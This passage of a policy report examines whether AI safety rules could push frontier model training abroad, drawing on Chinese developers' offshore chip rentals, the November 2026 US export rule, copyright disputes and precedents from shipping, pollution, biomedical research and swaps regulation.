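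The developer also tried to hide what it was doing. It had first used the same data centre in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking more strictly who used their chips, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, so the developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The engineers divided the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs. Huang and Lin note that the number of intermediaries made it hard to tell whether anyone had broken American rules. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

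This was a fairly small project. If each server had eight chips, as is usual, the developer had about 2,400 chips. At the speed assumed in the worked example, those chips would perform about 7.5 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a tenth of the American threshold.

### Renting by remote access

Larger developers soon stopped sending suitcases abroad and logged in to foreign data centres from China. According to a November 2025 Financial Times report, summarised by TechSpot, training had shifted steadily abroad since April of that year, when Washington restricted the H20, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. Alibaba and ByteDance leased clusters from non-Chinese owners in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, and used them for part of the training of their Qwen and Doubao models. Chinese developers increasingly ran the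 finished models at home on Chinese chips.

DeepSeek was the main exception. It had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans and kept its training in China. But staying had drawbacks. Huxiu reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips in 2025, it ran into unstable hardware and slow connections between chips, and repeatedly postponed the release.

Both Huxiu and Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, give details of individual deals:

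| Developer | Where or through whom | Chips | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | Glomfjord, Norway | 2,304 B200s | From May 2025 |
| INF Tech | Indonesian data centre | About 2,300 Blackwells | Reported November 2025 |
| Tencent | Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s for $1.2 billion | Agreed December 2025 |
| Tencent | Oracle in Southeast Asia | About 100,000 for $7 billion | Cancelled November 2026 |
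| Moonshot | Indonesian data centre | B300s for $150 million | Planned for 2027, reportedly cancelled |

The deals varied greatly in how much training they allowed. Tan points out that INF Tech had enough chips to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. A B200 does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100, so Tencent's 15,000 B200s could reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about 85 days if they formed one cluster.

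By 2026, rented chips abroad made up a large part of China's computing. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s that year and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (ServerNews, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites the institute's estimate that this was 23% of China's total in 2026. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at only 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. On that range, a million rented H100s would be 21% to 56% of the total. About two-thirds of the rented computing was in Southeast Asia.

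### The crackdown of November 2026

US officials had known about these rentals for years. Tan noted in May 2026 that BIS could have restricted them through conditions on chip exports but hadn't. Renting kept Chinese customers dependent on American technology, earned money for American companies and may have let US intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers were doing.

That changed quickly in November, amid a scandal over Nvidia's ties to a Singaporean company that rented chips to Chinese customers. Oracle dropped its Tencent deal after US officials objected. Chinese companies tried to reserve foreign capacity before the rules changed, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Moonshot discussed leasing at least 8,000 chips in Europe, mainly to run models, and also asked about training,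 according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Since the new BIS rule took effect on 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to serve all but fairly small Chinese customers.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when Tencent could train its next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Sources told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same report says the rule could push Z.AI's next flagship model into 2027. That model was already late, partly because American developers had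 become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers.

Suppliers reacted quickly. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks suspended loans for related projects. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). These figures are early, and many of the reports rely on unnamed sources. But the rule, which took effect in a single day, seems to have disrupted plans that companies had spent two years making.

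The displaced training could move to China or the United States. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more at home and run models abroad. That would be slow, because the two leading Chinese chips that Garcia Herrero compares perform 55% to 75% below an H100. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which would help close this gap.

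### What the Chinese case means for safety rules

The Chinese case strongly suggests that training is simple enough to move abroad. Alibaba kept its headquarters, staff and customers in China and moved only the computation. The Californian company in the worked example could do the same far more easily, because it wouldn't need front companies or hidden hard drives.

It would also have much less reason to. The export controls denied Chinese developers something they needed and couldn't buy at home. Losing that access again could delay every major Moonshot model by six months. Complying with the state safety laws would hurt a developer far less than a delay of that length.

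The Chinese developers also did not escape a rule of their own government. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI applies to services for the public in mainland China, so Alibaba had to follow the regulation when it offered a model there, wherever it had trained the model. The Chinese government had little reason to object to companies working around an American restriction. An American developer that went abroad to avoid American safety rules would be in a weaker position, because the government it was trying to avoid would also control its supply of chips.

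But control over the supply didn't lead to quick action. At least 28 months passed between the first known use of the Malaysian data centre and the November rule, and American companies profited from the rentals during that time. A gap in a safety rule could stay open just as long if closing it would hurt the same companies.

In October 2026, China proposed export controls that might restrict some offshore training by its own developers. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through a website, an app or an API. If Alibaba copied an unreleased model to Malaysian servers to train it further, that would closely resemble an overseas deployment and might need a licence. It is less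 clear whether training a new model there from scratch would need one, because no model would leave China, but the training software might count as a listed technology. Technology that is already public would be exempt. A Chinese developer training abroad could therefore need permission from the US for the chips and from China for the software.

### Copyright can depend on where training happens

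Copyright provides the clearest example of a lawsuit against an AI developer being decided by where training took place. A country's copyright law generally covers only copying done in that country, and training involves making many copies.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in the English High Court over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by downloading and storing Getty's images on computers in the UK during training. Stability tried to have this claim dismissed before trial, arguing that there was no evidence of training in the UK (DLA Piper, 2025). The court let the claim go ahead, but by the trial in June 2025 Getty had accepted that there was no such evidence and gave up the claim (Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*). The training had reportedly taken place on Amazon's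 servers (PetaPixel, *Getty Images Mostly Loses its Legal Battle Against Stability AI*, 2025).

This case is close to training offshore to escape a domestic law. Stability, a British developer, trained a model abroad, and a British court never ruled on whether the training was legal. But nobody has shown that Stability chose the servers to avoid British law. Amazon's American data centres were an ordinary place to rent a lot of chips, so any escape from British law looks accidental.

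Getty also argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK, a claim that didn't depend on where training happened. The judge rejected this in November 2025 because the model didn't store any of Getty's pictures. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". A week after the London judgment, a Munich court found in a case against OpenAI that a model which had memorised song lyrics did contain copies of them. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, training abroad will be much less useful against copyright claims, at least for models that memorise their training data.

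Briefly's *Getty loses UK copyright battle against Stability AI* reports that the London judge also said Getty might be able to sue in the country where the training took place. Getty had already sued Stability in the United States. Moving a training run therefore replaces one country's copyright law with another's, which helps the developer only if the new law is more favourable.

Japan and Singapore have copyright laws that permit copying for data analysis. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has allowed this, even commercially, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore's 2021 act permits copying for "computational data analysis" if the developer has lawful access to the works, and a contract can't take that permission away. The EU also allows commercial data mining, but copyright owners can opt out. A developer that wanted to train on works whose owners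 had opted out would therefore have a legal reason to do it in Singapore. There is no well-documented case of a large developer moving there for that purpose, although a company would be unlikely to publicize such a move.

The EU tried to remove this advantage in the AI Act. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs. Recital 106 says they should do so "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training takes place, so that nobody gains an advantage in the EU by using lower standards elsewhere. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself. A developer could argue that EU copyright law doesn't cover copying in Singapore, so a policy for complying with that law needn't cover it either. The counterargument is that the recital would then be almost pointless. Until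 the EU's Court of Justice decides, a developer that trains in Singapore and sells in Germany takes a legal risk.

### xAI's gas turbines near Memphis

A dispute inside the United States involved a move of only a few miles. xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and installed gas turbines because it couldn't get enough electricity from the grid in time. Environmental groups counted as many as 35 turbines at the site, which had no air-pollution permit for them. The county health department said turbines didn't need a permit if they stayed for less than 364 days. In July 2025 it gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

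xAI put turbines for its second Memphis data centre across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The chips were in Tennessee, but Mississippi regulated the turbines and let xAI run temporary ones for up to a year without a permit. xAI may have chosen Southaven partly to avoid the dispute in Memphis. But it had also bought a former power plant in Southaven, which would have been useful regardless of the dispute, and federal air-pollution law applies in both states.

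Air permits depend on where the pollution is, so moving a turbine can change which regulator is in charge. For AI safety rules, the dispute over xAI's turbines is more useful as a sign of how much developers value speed. xAI started its turbines first and argued about permits later, and developers would probably put up similar resistance to a safety rule that made them wait before training.

### Threats to leave, and what followed

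The best-known threat came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. He worried that the draft would treat systems such as GPT-4 as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company has since opened an office in Dublin and signed the EU's code of practice.

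The final act gave OpenAI part of what it wanted by not automatically classifying general-purpose models as high-risk. But it also imposes separate duties on those models, which the European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not. If Altman meant his threat to keep such models out of the law, it failed.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 made a similar argument in 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that this made no sense, because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were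 based.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main stated reason was that it regulated models by size without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings, but he also mentioned in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The next year he signed the lighter SB 53. It is hard to know how much the warnings about departures mattered, because members of Congress, investors and academics had also opposed the bill for other reasons.

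OpenAI reportedly considered leaving California in 2025 because of its restructuring plan, not AI safety rules. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed moving because the state's attorney general might block its plan to become a more conventional company. He had a say because California oversees charities and a non-profit controlled OpenAI. The company denied having plans to leave. When the attorney general, Rob Bonta, allowed the restructuring in October, he listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won.

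OpenAI has also warned the UK about "regulatory arbitrage". After the *Getty* case, a British copyright rule about training could well lead developers to train elsewhere. But a British safety rule that applied to models on sale in the UK would give them no reason to, because they would still have to follow it wherever they trained.

Elon Musk has carried out a threat to leave California, though not over AI. In July 2024 he announced that SpaceX would move its headquarters to Texas, citing a new California law about schools and children's gender identity. The move doesn't exempt SpaceX, which now owns xAI, from SB 53. Musk supported SB 1047 a month after announcing the move.

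### How a threat can weaken a rule even if nobody moves

A company loses little by threatening to leave, and the threat can work even if legislators think it is probably a bluff. Suppose a company brings a state $2 billion a year in wages and taxes, and a safety rule would benefit the state's residents by $50 million a year. If legislators see a 3% chance that the rule would drive the company away, the expected loss is $60 million a year, and they may drop the rule.

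If many governments reason this way, each may offer weaker rules than it would choose if it weren't competing with the others. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) argues that different rules in each country encourage companies to look for the country whose rules suit them best, but that governments struggle to agree on common rules because they also use regulation to help their own industries. The article suggests that groups of countries with similar interests may align their rules, while rivalry pushes others towards isolation.

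In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in the EU's AI Act and wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that they hoped would compete with American companies. The two governments worried about these developers' futures without either company having to threaten to leave.

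*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a version of the argument based on the fear of losing to a rival country. Politicians and companies argue that safety rules would let China overtake the United States, so each country drops its safeguards and all of them become less safe. Abiri replies that a lead gained this way doesn't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That is a reasonable objection to giving up safety rules for a few months' advantage, but it may understate how long a lead can last when one country also restricts the other's access to chips, as Moonshot's expected delays suggest.

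In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, partly because of the argument about China, but Congress didn't enact it. New York and Illinois then copied California's law and made parts of it stricter. This looks more like one of Lancieri's clubs than a competition among states to have the weakest rules, but the states converged on fairly light rules, and companies' warnings may have helped to keep them light.

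For most companies, leaving a large market would cost far more than following such rules. If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earned a tenth of it in the EU, leaving would cost it $2 billion a year, more than 60 times the $30 million a year assumed earlier for complying with the state laws. Even if the EU's rules cost several times as much to follow, the developer would lose money by leaving. Developers already pay very high salaries and rents to be near San Francisco, so the cost of a few more compliance staff is unlikely to drive them out.

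A threat about future investment is more believable. A developer that would never give up its Californian customers might still put its next office or data centre in another state, and legislators would notice the lost jobs. The move wouldn't change the developer's duties, and legislators who understood this would have less reason to weaken a safety law. They might still weaken it if the developer persuaded them that a lighter law would bring the jobs back.

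## What happened when rules drove risky research and production abroad in other fields?

Stricter rules have pushed some activities abroad on a large scale, including ship registration, swaps trading and car battery recycling. These activities were cheap to move, and most factories stayed put. Home governments seldom brought the activities back. When they regained some control, it was usually through something the company still needed from them, such as access to a port or a market.

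### Polluting factories mostly stayed

Since rich countries began to tighten their environmental rules in the 1970s, businesses have warned that dirty production would move to countries with weaker ones. Economists call this prediction the pollution haven hypothesis. The rival Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, holds that strict rules push companies to innovate in ways that can save them more than the rules cost.

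Simple comparisons between industries can hide the effect of pollution rules on trade. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2006; final version 2008) studied US trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. The United States imported no more from Mexico in the industries with the highest pollution-control costs than in those with the lowest. But Mexico had an advantage in labour-intensive goods, which are fairly clean to make, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of regulation. Levinson and Taylor therefore looked at how each industry changed over time.

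The cost data also posed a problem. If the dirtiest parts of an industry move to Mexico, the average pollution cost of what remains in the United States falls. The industry then seems to face lighter rules even though the rules are driving production away. The two economists therefore predicted each industry's costs from outside circumstances, such as how much pollution other industries produced in the same states.

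By this method, a 1% rise in an industry's pollution costs raised its net imports by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. For the average industry, the extra imports equaled about 10% of the growth in trade over the period. Net imports probably rose much more in the industries whose costs rose most. A simpler version of the estimate puts the extra net imports from Canada at an average of $302 million a year for the 20 hardest-hit industries, about half the growth in their trade with Canada. Levinson and Taylor warn against relying on this version for such extreme cases.

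Later research has mostly found small effects. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's review, *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), concludes that tighter rules increase imports of polluting goods, but mainly in a few sectors, and that other influences on trade matter far more. Their own study of 42 countries found that a 10% wider gap in energy prices between two countries raised imports by only 0.2%.

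One likely reason is that compliance is cheap. American manufacturing plants spent an average of 0.4% of their revenue complying with environmental rules in 2005, and even steelworks, paper mills and oil refineries spent only about 1%. The $30 million a year assumed earlier for complying with the state AI laws would be 0.15% of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion.

Averages can hide a stronger effect in "footloose" industries, which can move easily. The effect is also stronger over short distances. Dechezleprêtre and Sato describe research on New York State in which counties under strict air-quality rules attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties. A comparison of US states found no systematic effect on where new plants went. Neighbouring counties offer much the same workers, customers and transport, so a difference in regulation is more likely to determine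 where a plant goes. It would also be more likely to determine where an AI developer builds a data centre if two sites were otherwise equally good.

### New investment moves more easily than old plants

Recent studies have concentrated on carbon prices and measure "leakage", the share of a country's emission cuts offset by higher emissions abroad. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimate leakage for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries. The median is about 3%, but the average is 14%, because small open economies and industries such as basic metals have much higher rates. An earlier OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, puts leakage in cement and steel at around 13%.

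Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, pooled the results of studies on schemes that make companies hold permits for their emissions. They found a significant effect on investment, but not on international trade or on companies shifting emissions between their own sites. This suggests that companies keep their existing plants and put some new ones elsewhere. Even China's regional pilot schemes, where permits cost only about $5 a tonne on average, led companies to invest outside the regulated regions.

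The investment result rests on only four studies, but it matters for AI because developers need new data centres every year and can build the next one abroad while keeping their old sites. A steelmaker, by contrast, has to abandon a working furnace to leave. The trade finding is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the studies cover years when the EU gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, so they don't show what would have happened if those industries had paid the full price.

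A rule can still be useful even if it pushes some activity abroad. Economic Policy's *Exporting pollution* summarises research by Ben-David, Kleimeier and Viehs, which found that multinational companies headquartered in countries with strict environmental policies did more of their polluting in countries with weaker ones, but still emitted less carbon worldwide.

To limit leakage, the EU is now phasing out the free permits and charging for the carbon emitted in making certain imports. The charge has applied in full since 1 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* page. Importers of goods such as steel, cement and aluminium must buy certificates for those emissions, at a price based on EU permits. A steelmaker that left Germany to avoid the carbon price would now pay something similar on steel it sold back to Germany, but not on steel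 it sold outside the EU.

### Battery recycling moved to Mexico

Recycling car batteries releases lead, which damages children's brains. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in outdoor air by a factor of ten, while Mexico kept its limit at the old American level. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021) studied the effects of this change in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*.

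Lead in the air near the affected American plants fell by about 44%. US exports of used batteries to Mexico had been roughly constant for several years but quadrupled between the start of 2009 and the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants rose by 243% from 2008 to 2013, while it fell slightly in comparable Mexican industries. The share of babies born with a low birthweight within two miles of the Mexican plants started at 9.5% and rose by about 2 percentage points relative to areas slightly farther away.

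The new limit wasn't very expensive to meet. Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate of $9.6 million a year for 14 American plants combined, or less than $700,000 each. But Mexico already had recycling plants, so a company only had to send the batteries across the border. An activity may therefore move abroad even when compliance costs are low, because moving it may cost even less.

The United States continued to allow the exports. Mexico eventually responded with stricter rules for its own recycling plants, which took effect in January 2015.

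### Ships changed their flags, and ports began to inspect them

A ship is subject to the safety and crew rules of the country where its owner registers it. Many owners choose a country with which they have little connection, a practice known as using a flag of convenience. In 1922 the American owners of two passenger liners, the *Reliance* and the *Resolute*, moved them to Panama's register so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition.

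Labour costs later became a much bigger reason to register ships abroad. The US Maritime Administration found that in 2010 an American-flagged ship cost about 2.7 times as much to operate as a foreign-flagged one, mostly because of crew costs. Changing flags requires little more than paperwork and fees. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together now register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity, while fewer than 200 large ocean-going merchant ships fly the American flag.

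The US government did little to apply its labour law to American-owned ships under foreign flags. In *McCulloch v. Sociedad Nacional* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the law on union elections did not cover the foreign crews of Honduran-flagged ships that an American company owned through a subsidiary. But Congress has protected shipping between US ports, where the Jones Act of 1920 allows only American-built, American-owned and American-crewed ships to carry goods.

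Port countries found another way to regulate foreign ships. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker owned by an American oil company, spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil off France. Four years later, 14 European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports against international safety and pollution standards. Inspectors can hold a ship until its owner repairs it, and member countries can refuse entry to ships that repeatedly fail. They apply the same standards to ships whose flag state never signed the relevant treaty, so an owner can't avoid the standards by choosing that flag.

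The United States used access to its ports even more forcefully after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. A 1990 law required oil tankers in American waters to have double hulls, with the requirement phased in over time. It applied to ships under any flag, so the owner of a Liberian tanker had to comply or stop delivering oil to the United States.

Inspectors can examine a hull in port, but they depend largely on records and witnesses to learn what a crew did at sea. American prosecutors have dealt with this partly by charging companies that present false logbooks in US ports. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to pay $40 million in a case involving a Bermuda-flagged ship whose engineers had dumped oily waste off England and tried to hide it. Officials who test an AI model when it goes on sale would also struggle to learn how its developer had used it in the previous six months.

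### Stem-cell researchers found other funders

Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of human cell, but obtaining them destroys an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on these cells for the first time, but only on cell lines that already existed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, there were 21 such lines, and scientists worried about their quality. Researchers could still use new lines with private or state money if they kept that work separate from federally funded work.

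*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the effect by counting how often later papers by American and foreign scientists cited 16 important early papers on these cells. It did the same for RNA interference, another new and fast-growing area of biology, which the policy didn't affect. Comparing the two fields gave an estimate of how much stem cell research American scientists would have done without the policy.

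American research on the cells fell 35% to 40% below its expected level after the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the field recovered between 2004 and 2007. Research at the leading universities recovered almost completely, and work with foreign co-authors was less affected than work by Americans alone. Furman and colleagues conclude that the best-known universities found other funding, while some researchers continued with partners in less restrictive countries.

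The study counts papers rather than people, so it doesn't show how many scientists emigrated. A few did, including Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem-cell researcher who left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, in 2001. But most didn't need to leave, because they could avoid the restriction by changing funders.

Several American states then countered the federal policy by funding stem-cell research. California's voters approved $3 billion for it in 2004, and in December 2005 New Jersey became the first state to award research grants. President Obama removed the 2001 restriction in March 2009.

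### One embryo went from New York to Mexico

American doctors who wanted to use mitochondrial replacement faced a much stricter rule. The technique is meant to stop a mother from passing on certain diseases through her mitochondria, small structures in the cell that have their own DNA. A doctor removes the chromosomes from a donor's egg and replaces them with the mother's. Any resulting child has DNA from three people.

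Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from accepting applications to test treatments that create embryos with heritable genetic changes. *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science* explains that the FDA can't acknowledge receiving such an application. This effectively bans the trials, because a doctor can't lawfully start one unless the FDA accepts an application.

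John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, treated a Jordanian couple who had lost two children to mitochondrial disease. His team worked on the eggs in New York, froze the one suitable embryo and sent it to an affiliated clinic in Guadalajara, where doctors transferred it to the mother. The boy was born in April 2016. *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a legal comparison of several countries, reports that an ethics board in Mexico approved the procedure but none in the United States did.

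A member of the team had said they chose Mexico because it had "no rules". Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017) examined whether the procedure was legal under Mexican law in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*. They wrote their analysis before the news that the work on the eggs had taken place in New York, so even specialists had misjudged which country's laws applied to which step, and they later had to publish a correction.

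In August 2017 the FDA (2017) wrote to Zhang that his firm had formed the embryo in the United States and then exported it. According to Bangor Daily News' *FDA cracks down on company marketing three-parent babies* (2017), Zhang had already promised not to create more such embryos in the country. The FDA is not publicly known to have fined him, and in 2018 his company entered a venture with a Kyiv clinic that offered the technique.

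The FDA could object because Zhang's team had done an important step in New York. If the team had done everything in Guadalajara, the agency would have had a much weaker case. An AI developer with engineers in San Francisco and chips in Abu Dhabi similarly splits its work between countries, so US officials may still be able to regulate the work done in San Francisco.

Britain licensed the technique instead. By July 2025, doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births, all supervised by a regulator that had approved each case.

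### Did the US pause on virus research send it to Wuhan?

Gain-of-function research gives a virus new or stronger abilities. One purpose is to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) lifted the pause in December 2017, and the government replaced it with a special review for the riskiest projects.

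The dates don't support some critics' suggestion that the pause drove this research to China. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, started its NIH-funded project on bat coronaviruses in June 2014, more than four months before the pause. It passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology over five years. It also had a scientific reason to work with a Chinese laboratory, because bats in southern China carry viruses related to SARS.

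The work continued during the pause, and people still disagree about whether it should have. The Wuhan scientists attached the spike proteins of newly discovered bat viruses to another bat virus. NIH officials asked EcoHealth about these experiments in 2016 and decided that the pause didn't cover them, because the viruses were not known to infect people. They required EcoHealth to stop and report if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

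In one experiment, mice with a human version of the virus's receptor got sicker from a hybrid virus than from the original. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth denied. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had made the grant, said the work was not gain-of-function research under the government's definition, but the biologist Richard Ebright and Senator Rand Paul said it was. In May 2024 NIH's principal deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, testified that NIH had funded research in Wuhan that was gain-of-function in the broad sense of the term, but not the kind the special rules covered.

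None of this settles how the Covid-19 pandemic began. The viruses in the known experiments were too different from the pandemic virus to have been its source.

A funder can attach rules to money it sends abroad, but it may be unable to check whether anyone obeys them. NIH asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks and never received them. It could respond only by withholding money. In 2023 the US government barred the institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth for five.

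On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, including China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also paused such research in the United States until the government had a new policy, so a scientist with a federal grant couldn't avoid the pause by moving the work abroad. Violators could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The order has little effect on research that China funds itself, and it left officials to propose a way to cover privately funded research in the United States.

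Frontier developers get most of their money from customers and investors, so the government couldn't control their training by withholding research grants.

### Banks removed a promise from their swaps

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, for example payments at a fixed interest rate for payments at a variable one. In 2008 the insurer AIG needed a US government rescue after huge losses on credit default swaps, many of which its staff had arranged in London. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required dealers to report their swaps and to put many of them through clearing houses that cover the losses if one side fails to pay.

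The act covers activities abroad only if they have a "direct and significant" connection with US commerce or are meant to evade the rules. In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, issued guidance on what this meant. One important test was whether an American parent company guaranteed its foreign affiliate's debts.

American clearing rules generally applied to a swap between the London affiliates of two American banks if both parents had guaranteed their affiliates, although the CFTC could accept equivalent European rules instead. Without the guarantees, the affiliates counted as ordinary foreign companies and the American rules generally didn't apply. Large US banks therefore began removing the guarantees from their contracts, and their traders could stay at the same desks in London and trade with the same customers.

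Reuters reported in August 2015 that some US swaps markets had lost 95% of their trading volume in less than two years. Those trades did not necessarily all escape regulation, because the EU was introducing similar rules. But the risk to the United States may have changed very little, since a parent company might rescue its affiliate even without a legal duty. In 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion in assets from its struggling investment funds onto its own books, although it had no obligation to.

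The CFTC responded in November 2013, when its staff said that the rules also applied to foreign dealers' trades if people in the United States regularly arranged them, but the staff repeatedly postponed enforcement. In May 2016 the commission adopted a rule on margin, the collateral that protects each side if the other fails. The rule covered foreign subsidiaries in an American parent's consolidated accounts, even if the parent didn't guarantee their trades. A bank therefore couldn't avoid the rule by deleting a guarantee from a contract, and it couldn't easily leave a subsidiary out of its accounts.

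The commission proposed using the same test more widely, but in 2020 it adopted a narrower test that exempts many subsidiaries under comparable supervision, so regulators closed only part of the gap. Throughout this period, the Federal Reserve kept its power to supervise each banking group as a whole.

### How frontier training compares

The table describes each activity when the rule took effect, and frontier training as it is in December 2026.

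| Activity | Cost of moving | Need for the home market | Strictness of the rule | Remaining home leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polluting industry | High for most plants, low for used batteries | High, but imports can serve it | Usually light, much stricter for lead | Control of imports |
| Ships | Very low | High, because cargo must reach rich countries' ports | Costly, mainly through crew wages | Port inspections and entry bans |
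| Embryo research | Low for one patient, higher for a laboratory | Low | Limits on funding for stem cells, a ban in practice for mitochondrial replacement | Grants and any steps done at home |
| Gain-of-function virology | Moderate, because it needs a secure laboratory | Low, but some laboratories need US grants | Pause on federal funding | Grants only |
| Swaps | Very low | High | Substantial | Supervision of the parent bank |
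| Frontier training | Low with rented chips, high for a new campus | High | Light | The company, its sales and its supply of chips |

The cost of moving depends on whether the developer can rent existing chips or needs a new data center. If suitable chips are already available in Abu Dhabi, renting them is a little like removing a guarantee, because only a contract changes. If someone must first build a one-gigawatt campus, moving is more like building a new steelworks. Developers can therefore move a single training run fairly easily, but a country can't attract many runs without years of construction.

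Frontier developers need the home market, and in this they are most like shipowners. A tanker earns nothing if it can't enter a port where someone wants oil, and a developer needs rich customers to pay for its training runs. Zhang, by contrast, needed only one couple willing to travel. A developer that could pay for its models entirely with money from the Gulf states would be much harder to control by restricting its sales.

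Current AI safety rules are most like ordinary environmental rules, so developers are unlikely to move abroad in large numbers, though the investment evidence suggests that even light rules may influence where some new sites go. A ban on large training runs would be more like the rule on mitochondrial replacement. It would give a determined developer a strong reason to find a country that allows such runs, and past experience suggests that one might exist.

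A home government's remaining leverage over AI developers that train abroad is most like its leverage over banks, because the parent company stays within its jurisdiction. US control over chip exports has no equivalent in any of the five precedents; Panama, for example, didn't need an American licence to register a ship.

Lead from a Mexican recycling plant mostly harms people in Mexico, so American officials faced little domestic pressure to stop the battery exports. A dangerous AI model, by contrast, could harm Americans wherever its developer trained it, as a virus or a bank failure abroad could, so the US government has a stronger reason to act on AI than it had on batteries.

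Studies of 130 industries can show what usually happens, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a single unsupervised training run could be dangerous. An average leakage rate of 14% would be tolerable for a carbon price, but much more worrying if it meant that one frontier model in seven escaped every safety rule.

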